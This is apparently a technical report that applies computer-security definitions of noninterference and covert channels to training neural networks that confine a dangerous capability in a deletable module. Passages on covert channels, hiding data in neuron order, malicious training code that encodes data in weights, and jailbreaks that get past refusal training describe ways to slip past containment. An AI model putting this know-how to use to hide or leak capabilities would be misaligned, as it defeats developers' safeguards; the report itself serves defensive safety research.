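# Noninterference as a definition of capability containment in neural networks

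## Confining a capability to part of a network

Capability confinement is a way of training a neural network so that one dangerous ability collects in a part of the network that the developer chose beforehand. The developer can then delete that part, which should also remove the ability. Published methods include gradient routing (2024), selective gradient masking or SGTM (2025) and gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM (2026), which all control which parts of a network learn from which data. Experiments with small and medium-sized language models have had good results, but what should count as success is less settled. Computer security researchers have worked for half a century on the similar problem of keeping a secret inside one part of a system, and they have exact definitions of success. The best known, noninterference, requires that changing the secret change nothing that an outsider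 can observe. The question is whether definitions of this kind, made for data in programs, can be used to specify exactly when a network has confined a capability.

### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training compares the probabilities with real text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p, which is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 1/2, and about 4.6 when p is 1/100. The average loss over a body of text is the cross-entropy loss on that text, and lower is better.

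The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of text and moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; batch)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. In ordinary training, any batch can change any parameter. A page of virology makes small changes all over the network, on top of the changes from recipes and computer code, and nothing in the procedure confines knowledge of virology to a particular set of parameters.

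Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same two parts. The first is a set of attention heads. Each head takes a weighted sum of vectors from positions in the text so far and adds the result to a running vector at the current position. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a layer of hidden units, or neurons. Heads and neurons are convenient to set aside because the network still runs without a few of them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with SGTM that reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

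Fine-tuning trains a network further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to adapt a model, and attackers use it to restore capabilities that developers removed. Ablation means deleting part of a network or setting it to zero. This report calls the part to be ablated the module, or the designated parameters, and the rest of the network the core. The training text for the dangerous capability is the restricted data (most papers call it "forget" or "auxiliary" data), and all other training text is general data.

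### What counts as a capability

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which introduced GRAM, informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Definitions in the literature are usually no more precise. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin complain that a whole field of capability testing has developed without examining the notion. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a firmer definition, on which a model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even after small rewordings. It also separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or intervention can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would have to acquire by training. That distinction is most of what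 matters for safety, because anyone persistent enough can bring out a latent capability.

In practice, researchers rarely measure performance on tasks. They measure loss on a domain of text, and treat high loss on virology papers, for example, as a sign that a model is poor at virology. One reason is model size. The models of Shilov and colleagues had 64 million and 254 million parameters, too few to give meaningful results on direct tests of hazardous knowledge. Roland and colleagues give another reason, that loss predicts performance on downstream tasks well. Neither group regards loss as a full substitute for direct tests.

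An average loss can also mislead, because a model that predicts most biology tokens well but fails badly on a few can have the same average as one that knows little biology. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found that ablation had raised the loss broadly across biology tokens. A harder problem is that much of any virology paper is ordinary English and scientific prose, so even a model that has never seen virology will predict a good deal of it. A model's loss therefore means little without comparison to a reference model trained without the restricted data.

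### Why developers want it, and what else they have

Some knowledge can be used for both good and harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the examples of virology, which helps with vaccines and with deadly pathogens, and cybersecurity, which helps people patch vulnerabilities and exploit them. A developer with a single model must either give such knowledge to everybody or withhold it from everybody, including biosecurity laboratories with a good use for it. If the knowledge were in a removable module, the developer could choose which users have access to it. The developer could also delete the module before an open-weight release, where the model's parameters become public and the developer loses control over how people use them.

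The most common safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers usually add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Both safeguards act on behaviour and leave the knowledge in the parameters, so an attacker who finds a way past them (a "jailbreak") can use all of that knowledge. Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the GRAM work that developers also have to retune these safeguards for every release.

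Post-hoc unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it a little further to damage its performance on restricted text. The damage tends to be shallow. Shilov and colleagues applied one leading method, RMU, to a model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned the result on a half-biology mixture. Within 50 steps, or about 13 million tokens of biology, it had caught up with a model that had never undergone unlearning. Such methods miss the aim that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) state in *Gradient Routing*, which is that a model should lack the internal mechanism for a task rather than just perform badly at it.

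Data filtering removes the restricted text before training. In the same fine-tuning test, a model trained without biology or its neighbouring subjects needed 350 steps to catch up. Filtering is the usual gold standard for removal, but it depends on good labels, which are expensive. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its target with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. Filtering also produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so each different set needs its own training run.

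Confinement is meant to produce both the filtered and the unfiltered model from a single training run on all the data. After ablation, the SGTM model needed 350 steps to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model, though SGTM had slowed its training on general knowledge by about 6%. Like filtering, confinement probably doesn't protect against an attacker who pastes the missing knowledge into the prompt. The work is still at the research stage, and Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

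### Finding a capability and putting it somewhere

An apparently simpler approach is to train a model normally and then look for the parts responsible for virology. Much research has searched for capabilities this way, with some success. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random sets of attention heads, recorded how accuracy changed, and used regression to identify which heads mattered to which task. Switching off as few as five heads cut performance on the target task by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks mostly intact.

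This is weaker than it sounds for removing a capability. When Bair and colleagues kept the mathematics heads and switched off most of the others, the model did mathematics badly, so much of the computation happens elsewhere in the network. The heads are necessary but not sufficient, and an attacker who fine-tunes a model without them starts with the rest of the network intact. A head can also affect more than one task. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) raised one model's arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% by removing at most three heads. They also proved, for a much simplified network with two conflicting tasks, that training can produce a head whose removal helps one task and harms the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that transformers can store the same information in many places, in which case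 deleting one copy achieves little.

Single facts are even harder to localise. Huang, Liu and colleagues (*Capability Localization*, ICLR 2025) had a language model reword each of 1,000 facts four times, then ran three established localisation methods on all the versions. If a fact has a location, rewording it should not change that location. With every method, the locations found for different wordings of the same fact overlapped by less than 40%. One of the methods is based on the claim that editing a particular layer changes a fact because the fact is stored there, but Huang and colleagues found that editing other layers worked about as well. Chen, Cao and colleagues (*Knowledge Localization*, ICLR 2025) also argue that the assumption of a few "knowledge neurons" per fact may be too rigid.

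Huang and colleagues could locate what a class of examples had in common. They split a set of school mathematics problems in two, picked out the neurons that contributed most to each half, and found that the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.42%. Comparing this with the result for single facts is a little unfair, because an average over hundreds of problems will be steadier than a result from one sentence, whatever is happening inside the network. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for confinement, which normally targets a broad skill rather than a single fact.

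The alternative is to choose the weights first and confine the learning to them. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did this in *LACUNA* to test whether unlearning methods alter the right weights. They trained language models on the personal details of invented people and let each group of records update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied the unlearning methods and scored each one by the chance that a weight from the correct set shows more sign of targeted change than a weight from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515. A simple method that was given the location of the correct weights scored 0.915, and its erasures mostly held up better against attempts to recover the details.

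These were personal details, not skills, but placing a skill in chosen weights is probably also more promising than searching for it afterward. However, *LACUNA* establishes only which weights the private records updated. The other weights kept learning from general text in the same network and may still contain traces of those records, because controlling where updates go restricts only one route that information can take.

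### Lampson's confinement problem

Security researchers met this difficulty early. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs another person's program, a "service", on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner, and usually cannot tell if it does.

It is easy enough to forbid the service from keeping a memory between calls, writing to its owner's files or sending its owner messages. Lampson also described less obvious routes. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the service can encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. The service can open and close a file in a pattern that a second program detects by trying to open the same file. It can also vary how heavily it computes, and another program on the machine can read the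 message from the changes in speed. Lampson called routes like this last one covert channels, meaning channels not intended to carry information at all.

Forbidding the service to call any other program would stop all of these leaks, but Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. He proposed listing every channel and then blocking each one, or at least limiting how much it can carry. He conceded that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

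Training is a fairly close parallel. The restricted data is the secret, the training run is the program that has to use it, and the core parameters are what an outsider can eventually read. Updating the core with a gradient from restricted text is equivalent to writing the secret to the owner's file. Masking that gradient blocks this direct channel, but the run may still have indirect ones comparable to the bill or the changes in speed. The developer has the advantage that nobody designed the training run to leak anything. However, Lampson's customer was protecting data, whereas the developer is trying to contain a capability, which a network might learn by combining data nobody thought to restrict.

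### Three claims in one word

The claim that a network has confined virology to a module has three parts. First, the capability is absent outside the module, so the ablated model cannot do virology and cannot easily be fine-tuned to do it. Second, the capability is present with the module, so the intact model does virology well. Third, the module does nothing else, so deleting it removes only virology. The division is new here, and it matters because any one part can fail while the others hold. A model trained on filtered data, with an idle module added, satisfies the first and third parts but fails the second, so it is no use to the biosecurity laboratory. If the module is the entire network, the third part fails because deleting it also removes every other capability. If the core has learned a second copy of the capability, the first part fails because the ablated model can still do virology,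 even though the intact model does it well and general performance survives ablation.

Roland and colleagues report scores for GRAM that correspond to the three claims. Each score is a compute ratio, the fraction of its training run that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 means GRAM matched the fully trained ordinary model's loss. In a test on children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics whose module was active (the second claim) and 0.94 on general stories (the third). For the first claim, they score GRAM on topics whose modules they have deleted, both before and after brief fine-tuning. On one deleted topic, stories about deadlines, the ratio before fine-tuning was 0.61.

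Although that does not look much like absence, a model trained from scratch without any of the deadline stories scored 0.65, because most of what it takes to predict them is in every other story too. The second and third claims concern usefulness, so ordinary performance tests can settle them. Testing the first requires comparing two training runs, one with the restricted data and one without, to see whether anything in the core makes it possible to tell which run produced it.

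## Noninterference in computer security

Security researchers define confidentiality by comparing two runs in this way. The idea goes back to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), who complained in *Security Policies and Security Models* that the literature contained many security models but no explanation of what a security model was. They proposed describing a system separately from the requirement it must meet, and stating the requirement in terms of what each user can see.

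### Users, commands and outputs

The model is a machine that is always in some state. Users give it commands, each of which may change the state, and in any state the machine shows each user some output. A history is a list of who gave which command, such as (Alice, save a file), (Bob, list the files). Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the history w, and let purge(w, G) be the same history without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

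out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u)

for every history w and every user u in G′. If G is the people who handle secrets and G′ is everybody else, then everybody else must always see what they would have seen if the people in G had never touched the machine.

This condition is strict. Suppose the policy is that commands to create, change or delete a certain file must not interfere with Bob. If the file didn't exist at the start, the machine's output to Bob must keep showing it as nonexistent, whatever anyone has done to it since. The condition also covers every possible history, so running one history with and without the secret commands can reveal a violation but can't rule one out. Ruling one out requires a proof, which Goguen and Meseguer expected to proceed by induction over the commands. Later "unwinding" theorems reduce the condition on whole histories to checks on single steps.

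*Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, identifies three implicit assumptions in the model: the machine contains nothing sensitive at the start, sensitive information enters only through commands, and users learn information only through outputs. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude cases where a user infers a secret from information they are allowed to have.

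The definition therefore protects only information that users put in. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, describes a system that turns a public number into a secret cryptographic key. The system has no secret input, so it would still satisfy noninterference if its designer added a public channel that repeats every key. McLean's remedy is to treat the program that generates the keys as a secret input.

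### Two runs of one program

Later researchers adapted the definition to single programs, where the secret is a value in memory rather than a user's commands. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of tax software that reads a customer's finances and also sends billing information to its vendor, much like the service in Lampson's confinement problem.

The analysis starts by labelling each of the program's variables L (low, or public) or H (high, or secret). A memory is an assignment of a value to every variable. Two memories µ and ν are low-equivalent, written µ ∼L ν, if they give the same value to every L variable. Their H variables can differ in any way. A program c satisfies noninterference if, for all memories µ and ν,

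µ ∼L ν implies c(µ) ∼L c(ν)

where c(µ) is the memory that remains after running c on µ, and both runs finish. In words, if two runs start with the same public values, they must end with the same public values.

The four programs below each have a public variable, `leak`, and a secret variable, `secret`. The first two follow Smith, the third adapts an example from Sabelfeld and Myers's *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003), and the fourth is original to this report. Each program runs twice, once with `secret = 4` and once with `secret = 7`.

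| Program | Final leak if secret = 4 | Final leak if secret = 7 | Noninterference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| leak = secret | 4 | 7 | No |
| if secret is even, leak = 0; otherwise leak = 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| the same branch, followed by leak = 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| count secret down to zero, then leak = 0 | 0, after 4 rounds | 0, after 7 rounds | Yes, if nobody times it |

The direct copy is an explicit flow because the program moves secret data straight into a public variable. The branch is an implicit flow. It writes only the constants 0 and 1 to `leak`, and neither is secret, but which one it writes depends on the secret and reveals its last bit.

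Implicit flows can happen even when the program skips an assignment. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, considered the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0" with b initially nonzero. If b is unchanged afterwards, an observer knows that a was not 0. A monitor watching that run would have nothing to block, because the program never executed the assignment. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that confidentiality is a property of all the program's possible runs and not of any single run. Theorists now call such properties hyperproperties.

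### Effects, not access

The third program reads the secret, branches on it and writes the result to a public variable, but it is secure because the last instruction overwrites that result. Noninterference allows a program to read and compute anything, as long as the secret does not affect the final public values.

Access control instead restricts who can open a file. As Sabelfeld and Myers point out, it does not control where the data goes after an authorised program has read it. Each approach can permit something the other forbids. McLean gives the example of an uncleared user who orders the machine to copy a secret file over a top-secret one without seeing either. Noninterference permits this because nothing the user sees depends on the files' contents. The best-known access-control model, by Bell and LaPadula, forbids it on the usual reading because the command has to read the secret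 file. Conversely, according to the Purdue notes, Bell and LaPadula's rules do not stop covert channels, which noninterference rules out if they affect the modelled outputs.

Checking for effects is harder than checking for access. The usual method, which Smith describes, is for a compiler to enforce a few rules on the program text. Any expression containing a secret variable counts as secret. The program may not assign a secret expression to a public variable, which prevents explicit flows. It also may not assign anything to a public variable inside a branch or loop whose condition is secret, which prevents implicit flows. Volpano, Smith and Irvine proved that every program that obeys these rules satisfies noninterference.

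The rules also reject some safe programs. They reject the third program, for example, because it assigns to `leak` inside a secret branch. Any checker that never passes a leaky program will sometimes reject a safe one. This is because a program can branch on a secret, start a long calculation and write to a public variable only if the calculation finishes. Whether that program leaks depends on whether the calculation finishes, and no general method can determine that.

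### What the observer can measure

The countdown satisfies the definition, but anyone who times it can estimate the secret, a leak called a timing flow. Similarly, if a program loops forever unless the secret is zero, then whether it finishes reveals whether the secret is zero. The definition permits this leak too, because it compares only runs that finish.

Sabelfeld and Myers handle such cases by making the observer an explicit part of the definition. They require that runs from low-equivalent starting states produce behaviours related by ≈L, meaning that the observer cannot tell them apart. The countdown is secure if ≈L compares only final public values, but insecure if ≈L also compares the number of steps.

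Counting steps may still be too crude. Smith gives a program that appears to do the same amount of work whatever the secret is. It updates the first or second of two arrays, depending on the secret, then updates the first, and repeats this 100,000 times. On a server with a small memory cache, it took twice as long when the secret was 0, because the two arrays kept pushing each other out of the cache. The program's text does not reveal this. Other observers might measure the power a chip draws, or notice when a disk fills up. A proof of noninterference therefore assumes a list of things the observer can see, and it does not cover an attacker who can see anything else.

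### Levels of secrecy, and integrity

Two levels are enough for these examples, but most organisations have more. Denning's model has a set of security classes and a relation A → B, meaning that information in class A may flow into class B. She argued that any sensible relation must be transitive, because data that may move from A to B, and from B to C, can reach C anyway. If two classes may exchange everything, they might as well be one class. Any two classes also need a least upper bound, which is the lowest class that may receive information from both, because programs combine data from different sources. With finitely many classes, and a lowest class for things like constants, these properties make the classes a structure called a lattice.

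The simplest lattice is a single ranking, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A more flexible kind uses sets of labels. Denning imagined a system holding medical, financial and criminal records. Medical information may flow only into files whose labels include "medical", and anything a program calculates from both medical and financial records may flow only into files with both labels. Neither label outranks the other, so a purely medical file and a purely financial one may not receive information from each other.

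To extend noninterference to a lattice, one repeats the comparison of two runs for each level. If two memories agree on everything at or below that level before the program runs, they must still agree on it afterward. Someone with access only to medical files should then be unable to detect changes to the financial or criminal records. Goguen and Meseguer's version is more general in that it does not assume that permission to flow is transitive. It therefore allows intransitive policies, where information may get from A to C only through an intermediary B, such as a censor.

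The same mathematics covers integrity, which means protecting trusted data from untrusted sources. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with observing that integrity is the mirror image of confidentiality. To test confidentiality, one varies the secret inputs and checks that the public outputs stay the same; the test for integrity does this with untrusted inputs and trusted outputs. Smith's lattice for integrity places "untainted" below "tainted", so untainted data may flow into tainted variables but not the reverse.

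The symmetry between confidentiality and integrity is imperfect, because a program can corrupt its own trusted data by calculating wrongly, without any outside influence. Noninterference rules out corruption from outside, but ruling out the program's own mistakes as well would require a proof that the program is correct.

### Chance

The definition so far assumes that a program always does the same thing from the same starting memory. Programs that use random numbers, or that run several threads at once in no fixed order, can produce different public results from identical memories, so they would fail the definition even if they contained no secrets.

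One repair, possibilistic noninterference, requires that changing the secret not change which public results are possible. This is too weak, because the probabilities of those results can still depend on the secret. Smith describes a program with two threads and a secret between 1 and 100. One thread copies the secret into the variable leak, and the other puts a random number from 1 to 100 there. A coin flip decides which thread goes last and so sets the final value. Any number from 1 to 100 can come up whatever the secret is, so the program passes. But the true secret comes up with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/100 = 101/200, and each other number with probability 1/200. An observer who starts with no idea of the secret has a 1% chance of guessing it, and seeing the result of a single run raises that chance to just over 50%.

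Probabilistic noninterference closes this gap by comparing the probabilities themselves. Whenever µ ∼L ν, it requires that

Pr[c(µ) has public values v] = Pr[c(ν) has public values v]

for every possible set of public values v. The two-thread program fails, because its most likely result moves with the secret.

A simple cipher satisfies probabilistic noninterference. It takes a secret bit m, picks a random bit r, and publishes m XOR r, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If r is a fair coin flip, the published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever m is. The Purdue notes discuss a similar cipher in which a second secret user supplies the random bits. Goguen and Meseguer's original condition rejects that cipher because purging the secret commands removes the random bits along with the message, which changes the public output. A possibilistic condition, which considers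 only which outputs are possible, is too weak, since it would accept the first cipher even if r were 0 in 99% of cases and the published bit nearly always equaled m.

### Refinement and composition

Engineers often begin with a loose specification and narrow it down to working code, a process they call refinement. Refinement normally preserves the properties they have proved of the specification, because if every behaviour the specification allows is acceptable, so is every behaviour in a subset of them.

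Refining a system that is secure in the possibilistic sense can make it insecure. If the cipher's specification requires only that r be 0 or 1, a programmer can satisfy it by always setting r to 0, but the machine then publishes the secret. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* (McLean, 1994) gives a more extreme case. A system that can do anything at all is secure in the possibilistic sense, because whatever the public sees is compatible with every secret. One legitimate refinement of it keeps only the behaviours in which each secret input reappears as the next public output, so it leaks everything. The original system was secure because it could have behaved in other ways, and the refinement removes those alternatives.

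The choice of scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which thread runs next, can have the same effect. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a program in which one thread sets a public variable to 1, after a delay if the secret is 1, while another thread sets the same variable to 0. If the threads can run in any order, either final value is possible whatever the secret is. Under a scheduler that alternates between the threads, a secret of 1 makes the delayed thread likely to finish last and leave the variable at 1, so a difference in timing becomes a difference in the public variable.

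McCullough extended noninterference to nondeterministic systems with a condition called generalized noninterference. Roughly, it requires that for any possible behaviour of the system and any change to the secret inputs, another possible behaviour has the new secret inputs and the same public events. McLean recounts that McCullough then rejected this condition because connecting two systems that each satisfy it can produce an insecure system.

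A variation on the cipher, constructed for this report, shows how this can happen. The machine first sends r out on a secret channel, then accepts a secret bit m, and then publishes m XOR r. By itself, it satisfies the form of generalized noninterference that McLean uses, since for any m there is some r that would have produced the same published bit. A helper connected to the machine receives r and sends back m = k XOR r, where k is the helper's own secret bit. The helper publishes nothing, so it is trivially secure by itself, but the pair publishes k XOR r XOR r, which equals k.

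Feedback causes the failure. The machine was safe as long as m was independent of r, but the loop let the helper choose m after seeing r. McLean found that connecting systems in a one-way chain generally preserves possibilistic security properties, while feedback generally does not. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems with feedback that preserves it. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, instead proposed a stronger condition, restrictiveness, which holds for any connected collection of systems that each satisfy it.

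Even small differences between definitions of noninterference matter. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, studied the version that several practical checking tools enforce, which lets a secret affect whether public computation makes progress. They showed that two systems that satisfy this version can form an insecure system when they run side by side and each keeps getting its turn. Systems that satisfy a stricter version, which also prevents secrets from affecting progress, remain secure when combined. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, found that formally verified systems use distinct versions of the definition, often with small variations that complicate what their proofs guarantee. Because "noninterference" now names a family of conditions, a claim to have proved it means little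 unless it specifies which condition was proved.

### Useful programs break the rule

The most common complaint about noninterference is that it forbids too much. For example, any working program that checks a four-digit PIN violates it, because the program's public output depends on the secret PIN. Suppose two memories contain the same public guess, 1234, but the secret PIN is 1234 in the first and 5678 in the second. The program accepts the guess in the first run and rejects it in the second. Even when the program rejects a guess, the user learns that one of the 10,000 possible PINs is wrong.

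Many other useful programs have the same problem. Smith mentions a census, which has to publish totals that depend on each household's private answers. An encryption program publishes text that depends on the secret message. McLean adds that operating systems routinely tell users how much storage is free, which depends partly on what other users have stored. Hiding this figure could slow a system down more than its owners will accept, so they may prefer to permit the flow of information and monitor it.

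Researchers have responded in two main ways. One is declassification, in which the designer specifies what information the program may release and forbids everything else. Jif, a version of Java that checks information flow, lets programmers mark such releases in the code. Smith cites a program of about 4,500 lines for playing poker without a trusted dealer. It uses several declassifications, for instance to treat a secret as public once the program has encrypted it. The other response is to measure the leak and accept it if it is small enough. Sabelfeld and Myers describe proposals to call a PIN checker secure if the probability of a leak stays below some threshold, or to require noninterference only up to a small error.

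Both responses give up the simplicity of requiring no flow. Smith's worry is that it seems hard to allow small leaks without letting a malicious program exploit them to leak a great deal. The PIN checker has this weakness even though it isn't malicious. One wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 possible PINs, but without a limit on attempts, someone who keeps guessing will eventually learn the whole PIN.

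## Stating noninterference for a neural network

To apply noninterference to a confined network, a developer has to decide what counts as the program, the secret and the public output. One option is to treat the module as the secret and the ablated model's outputs as public, but noninterference would then be no evidence of confinement. It would be evidence if the developer instead treated the restricted data as the secret, the training run as the program, and whatever that run leaves outside the module as the public output.

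### Deleting the module proves nothing

Let C stand for the core parameters, M for the module's parameters, and f(x; C, M) for the network's next-token probabilities after a prompt x. Ablation replaces M with zeros, so the ablated model computes f(x; C, 0). If M is the secret, noninterference requires this output to be the same for every value of M. This requirement always holds because M does not appear in f(x; C, 0).

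GRAM makes this easy to see. In the network that Roland and colleagues built, each MLP layer adds up the outputs of a core part E₁ and several modules:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, and each m is either 0 or 1. Setting m₂ to 0 removes the second module's term, whatever the module's weights are.

The same proof works for networks that have not confined any capability. A developer could train an ordinary model, pick 64 neurons at random, call them the virology module and delete them. The resulting network would satisfy the condition but could probably still do virology. McLean's key generator has the same problem, because its sensitive information was also in a part of the system that the definition didn't treat as secret. At most, the condition checks that the deletion was complete, for example that no remaining component still reads from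 the module. The core may still have its own copy of the capability, depending on how the network was trained.

### Training as the program

*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) defines noninterference with the training data as the secret. In one example, a company trains a code-completion model on all its repositories, although each engineer is allowed to read only some of them. The model's suggestions to an engineer should not depend on code that the engineer is not allowed to see.

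Their definition divides a dataset D into m security domains, d₁ to d_m. A user's access policy a is the set of domains that the user may read. Two datasets D and D′ are equivalent for that user, written D =ₐ D′, if they have the same contents in every domain in a. They can differ in any way elsewhere. Let model_D(a, x) ⇓ o mean that the model trained on D, given policy a and query x, returns the distribution o over all possible outputs. The model satisfies noninterference for policy a if, for all queries x and all datasets D and D′,

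D =ₐ D′ and model_D(a, x) ⇓ o and model_D′(a, x) ⇓ o′ together imply o = o′

Because o is a distribution, a small change in the probability of one token violates the condition, even if the most likely answer stays the same. The condition covers every x, including prompts that nobody has thought of yet. It is also termination-sensitive, meaning that the inaccessible data may not affect when the output ends. Tiwari and colleagues meet the definition with an architecture that trains a separate module on each domain.

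A network with one module needs only two domains, general data G and restricted data R. The public's policy contains only G, so the ablated model must give the same answers regardless of what R was. A trusted biosecurity laboratory's policy contains both domains. Two datasets are then equivalent only if they are identical, so the condition places no restriction on the model.

When a network has several modules, the condition covers the modules a user gets as well as the core. GRAM's "capability profiles", which list those modules, are in effect access policies. If a user has the cybersecurity module but not the virology one, neither the core nor the cybersecurity module may depend on the virology papers. Testing only the core would miss any virology that the cybersecurity module had learned.

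The developer also has to decide which system produces the public outputs. After ablation, Shilov and colleagues fitted a correction to their model's output scores, one number for each of 50,257 tokens, using both restricted and general text. The correction prevents misleadingly high losses, and they applied it to the filtered models too, so the comparison was fair. But because the system they measured included a correction fitted partly to restricted text, it would fail a strict test of noninterference even if the ablated network alone passed.

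### From outputs to parameters

Tiwari and colleagues' observer sends queries and reads answers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also inspect the parameters and train them further. This calls for a stronger condition, stated here for confinement. Let core(G, R, s) be the core parameters that training produces from general data G, restricted data R and random seed s, the number that fixes all the random choices in the run. Parameter-level noninterference requires

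core(G, R, s) = core(G, R′, s)

for all G and s, and for all permitted alternatives R and R′.

This implies the output version. The ablated model computes f(x; C, 0), which depends only on the prompt x and the core C, so two ablated models with identical cores must give identical answers to every prompt.

The reverse is false, as a toy example constructed for this report shows. Suppose the core contains a neuron whose activation h(x) is high when a text concerns a certain viral protein, but the weight w that connects the neuron to the output is 0. The neuron contributes w × h(x) = 0 on every prompt, so a second core whose neuron computes something useless would give exactly the same answers. The two cores differ once somebody fine-tunes them, because the gradient for w is proportional to h(x). In the first core, the first fine-tuning steps on virology text move w away from 0, and the attacker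 can use a detector they never had to train. A condition on outputs cannot distinguish this latent knowledge from its absence.

Parameters can also contain hidden data that has no effect on behaviour. Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the layer's function unchanged apart from rounding. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096! possible orders, so the order alone could store about 43,000 bits, or roughly 5 kilobytes.

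*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) demonstrated a practical attack of this kind, in which a malicious supplier of training code later gets to see the finished model. The code encodes training data directly in the parameters. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents this way, with no loss of accuracy. Equal accuracy is a looser standard than equal outputs, and nobody designs a confinement method to leak data. The dormant neuron is the more realistic worry, because ordinary training could produce something like it by accident.

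### One seed or many

The condition above compares runs with the same seed. A weaker version, modelled on probabilistic noninterference, lets individual runs differ and compares only the probabilities of the resulting cores:

Pr[core(G, R, s) ∈ K] = Pr[core(G, R′, s) ∈ K]

for every set K of possible cores, where the probability is over random seeds. The first version implies the second, since runs that match seed by seed also match overall.

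Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, use probabilities in the same way, but for a model's answers rather than its parameters. They require that, for each query, the distribution of answers over the randomness of training be independent of data the user is not allowed to see. They describe this guarantee as perfect secrecy.

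This condition is too weak if it is applied to each query separately. Suppose b is a secret bit of the restricted data and training draws a random bit r. The model answers one query with r and another with r XOR b. Neither answer alone reveals anything about b, but anyone who asks both questions can XOR the answers to get b. The condition therefore has to cover the answers to all queries jointly. Wutschitz and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate model for each group of users, avoids this problem because no model is trained on data that its users aren't allowed to read. The condition on core parameters also avoids it, because the parameters determine all the answers.

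A similar example shows that equal distributions are not always enough, even for parameters. If the core stores only r XOR b, its distribution does not depend on b. But researchers often publish their training code and seeds, and anyone who has both can recompute r and use it to recover b from the core. Fixing the seed can make a secure system insecure, just as refining a loose specification into code can. If the seed is public, the developer needs the fixed-seed version of the definition.

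Fixed seeds also make violations easier to detect, because a one-bit difference between two runs is enough, but identical runs are hard to produce. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, points out that training depends on the order and grouping of examples, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer's internal state and even the order in which the hardware adds numbers. "The model trained without these examples" refers to a single model only when all of these are specified. He fixed these details on a single GPU and reran part of the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model without a random 5% of the examples. The result matched a separate run of the same specification in all 2,775,208,960 model values. Exact comparison is therefore possible at that scale, although his guarantee doesn't extend across different hardware.

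Comparing distributions takes many more runs. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning results can vary considerably with the seed of the original training run, and that repeating only the unlearning step with new seeds typically does not compensate for this. Its image-classification experiments used 75 training seeds. The main experiments on SGTM and GRAM used about three runs each. That is enough to estimate an average loss, but not to establish that two distributions over millions of parameters are equal.

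### What may differ between the two runs

The definition also needs a list of permitted changes to the restricted data. The developer might alter the text, remove it, or replace it. Wutschitz and colleagues treat removal as a special case of alteration, because one of the possible datasets contains only what the user may read. This is mathematically valid, but removing examples from a training run leaves gaps, and the developer has to decide what to do with them.

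Replacing the filtered-out data with more general data changes the public input as well as the secret. Shilov and colleagues did this in their filtered baselines, which trained for the same number of steps as the other models. The extra general text raised the baselines' general knowledge to the level the unfiltered model would have reached with about 10% more compute under the weaker filter and 15% more under the stricter one. This comparison is sensible for a developer with a fixed budget, but it doesn't test noninterference, which requires a reference model trained on exactly the same general data.

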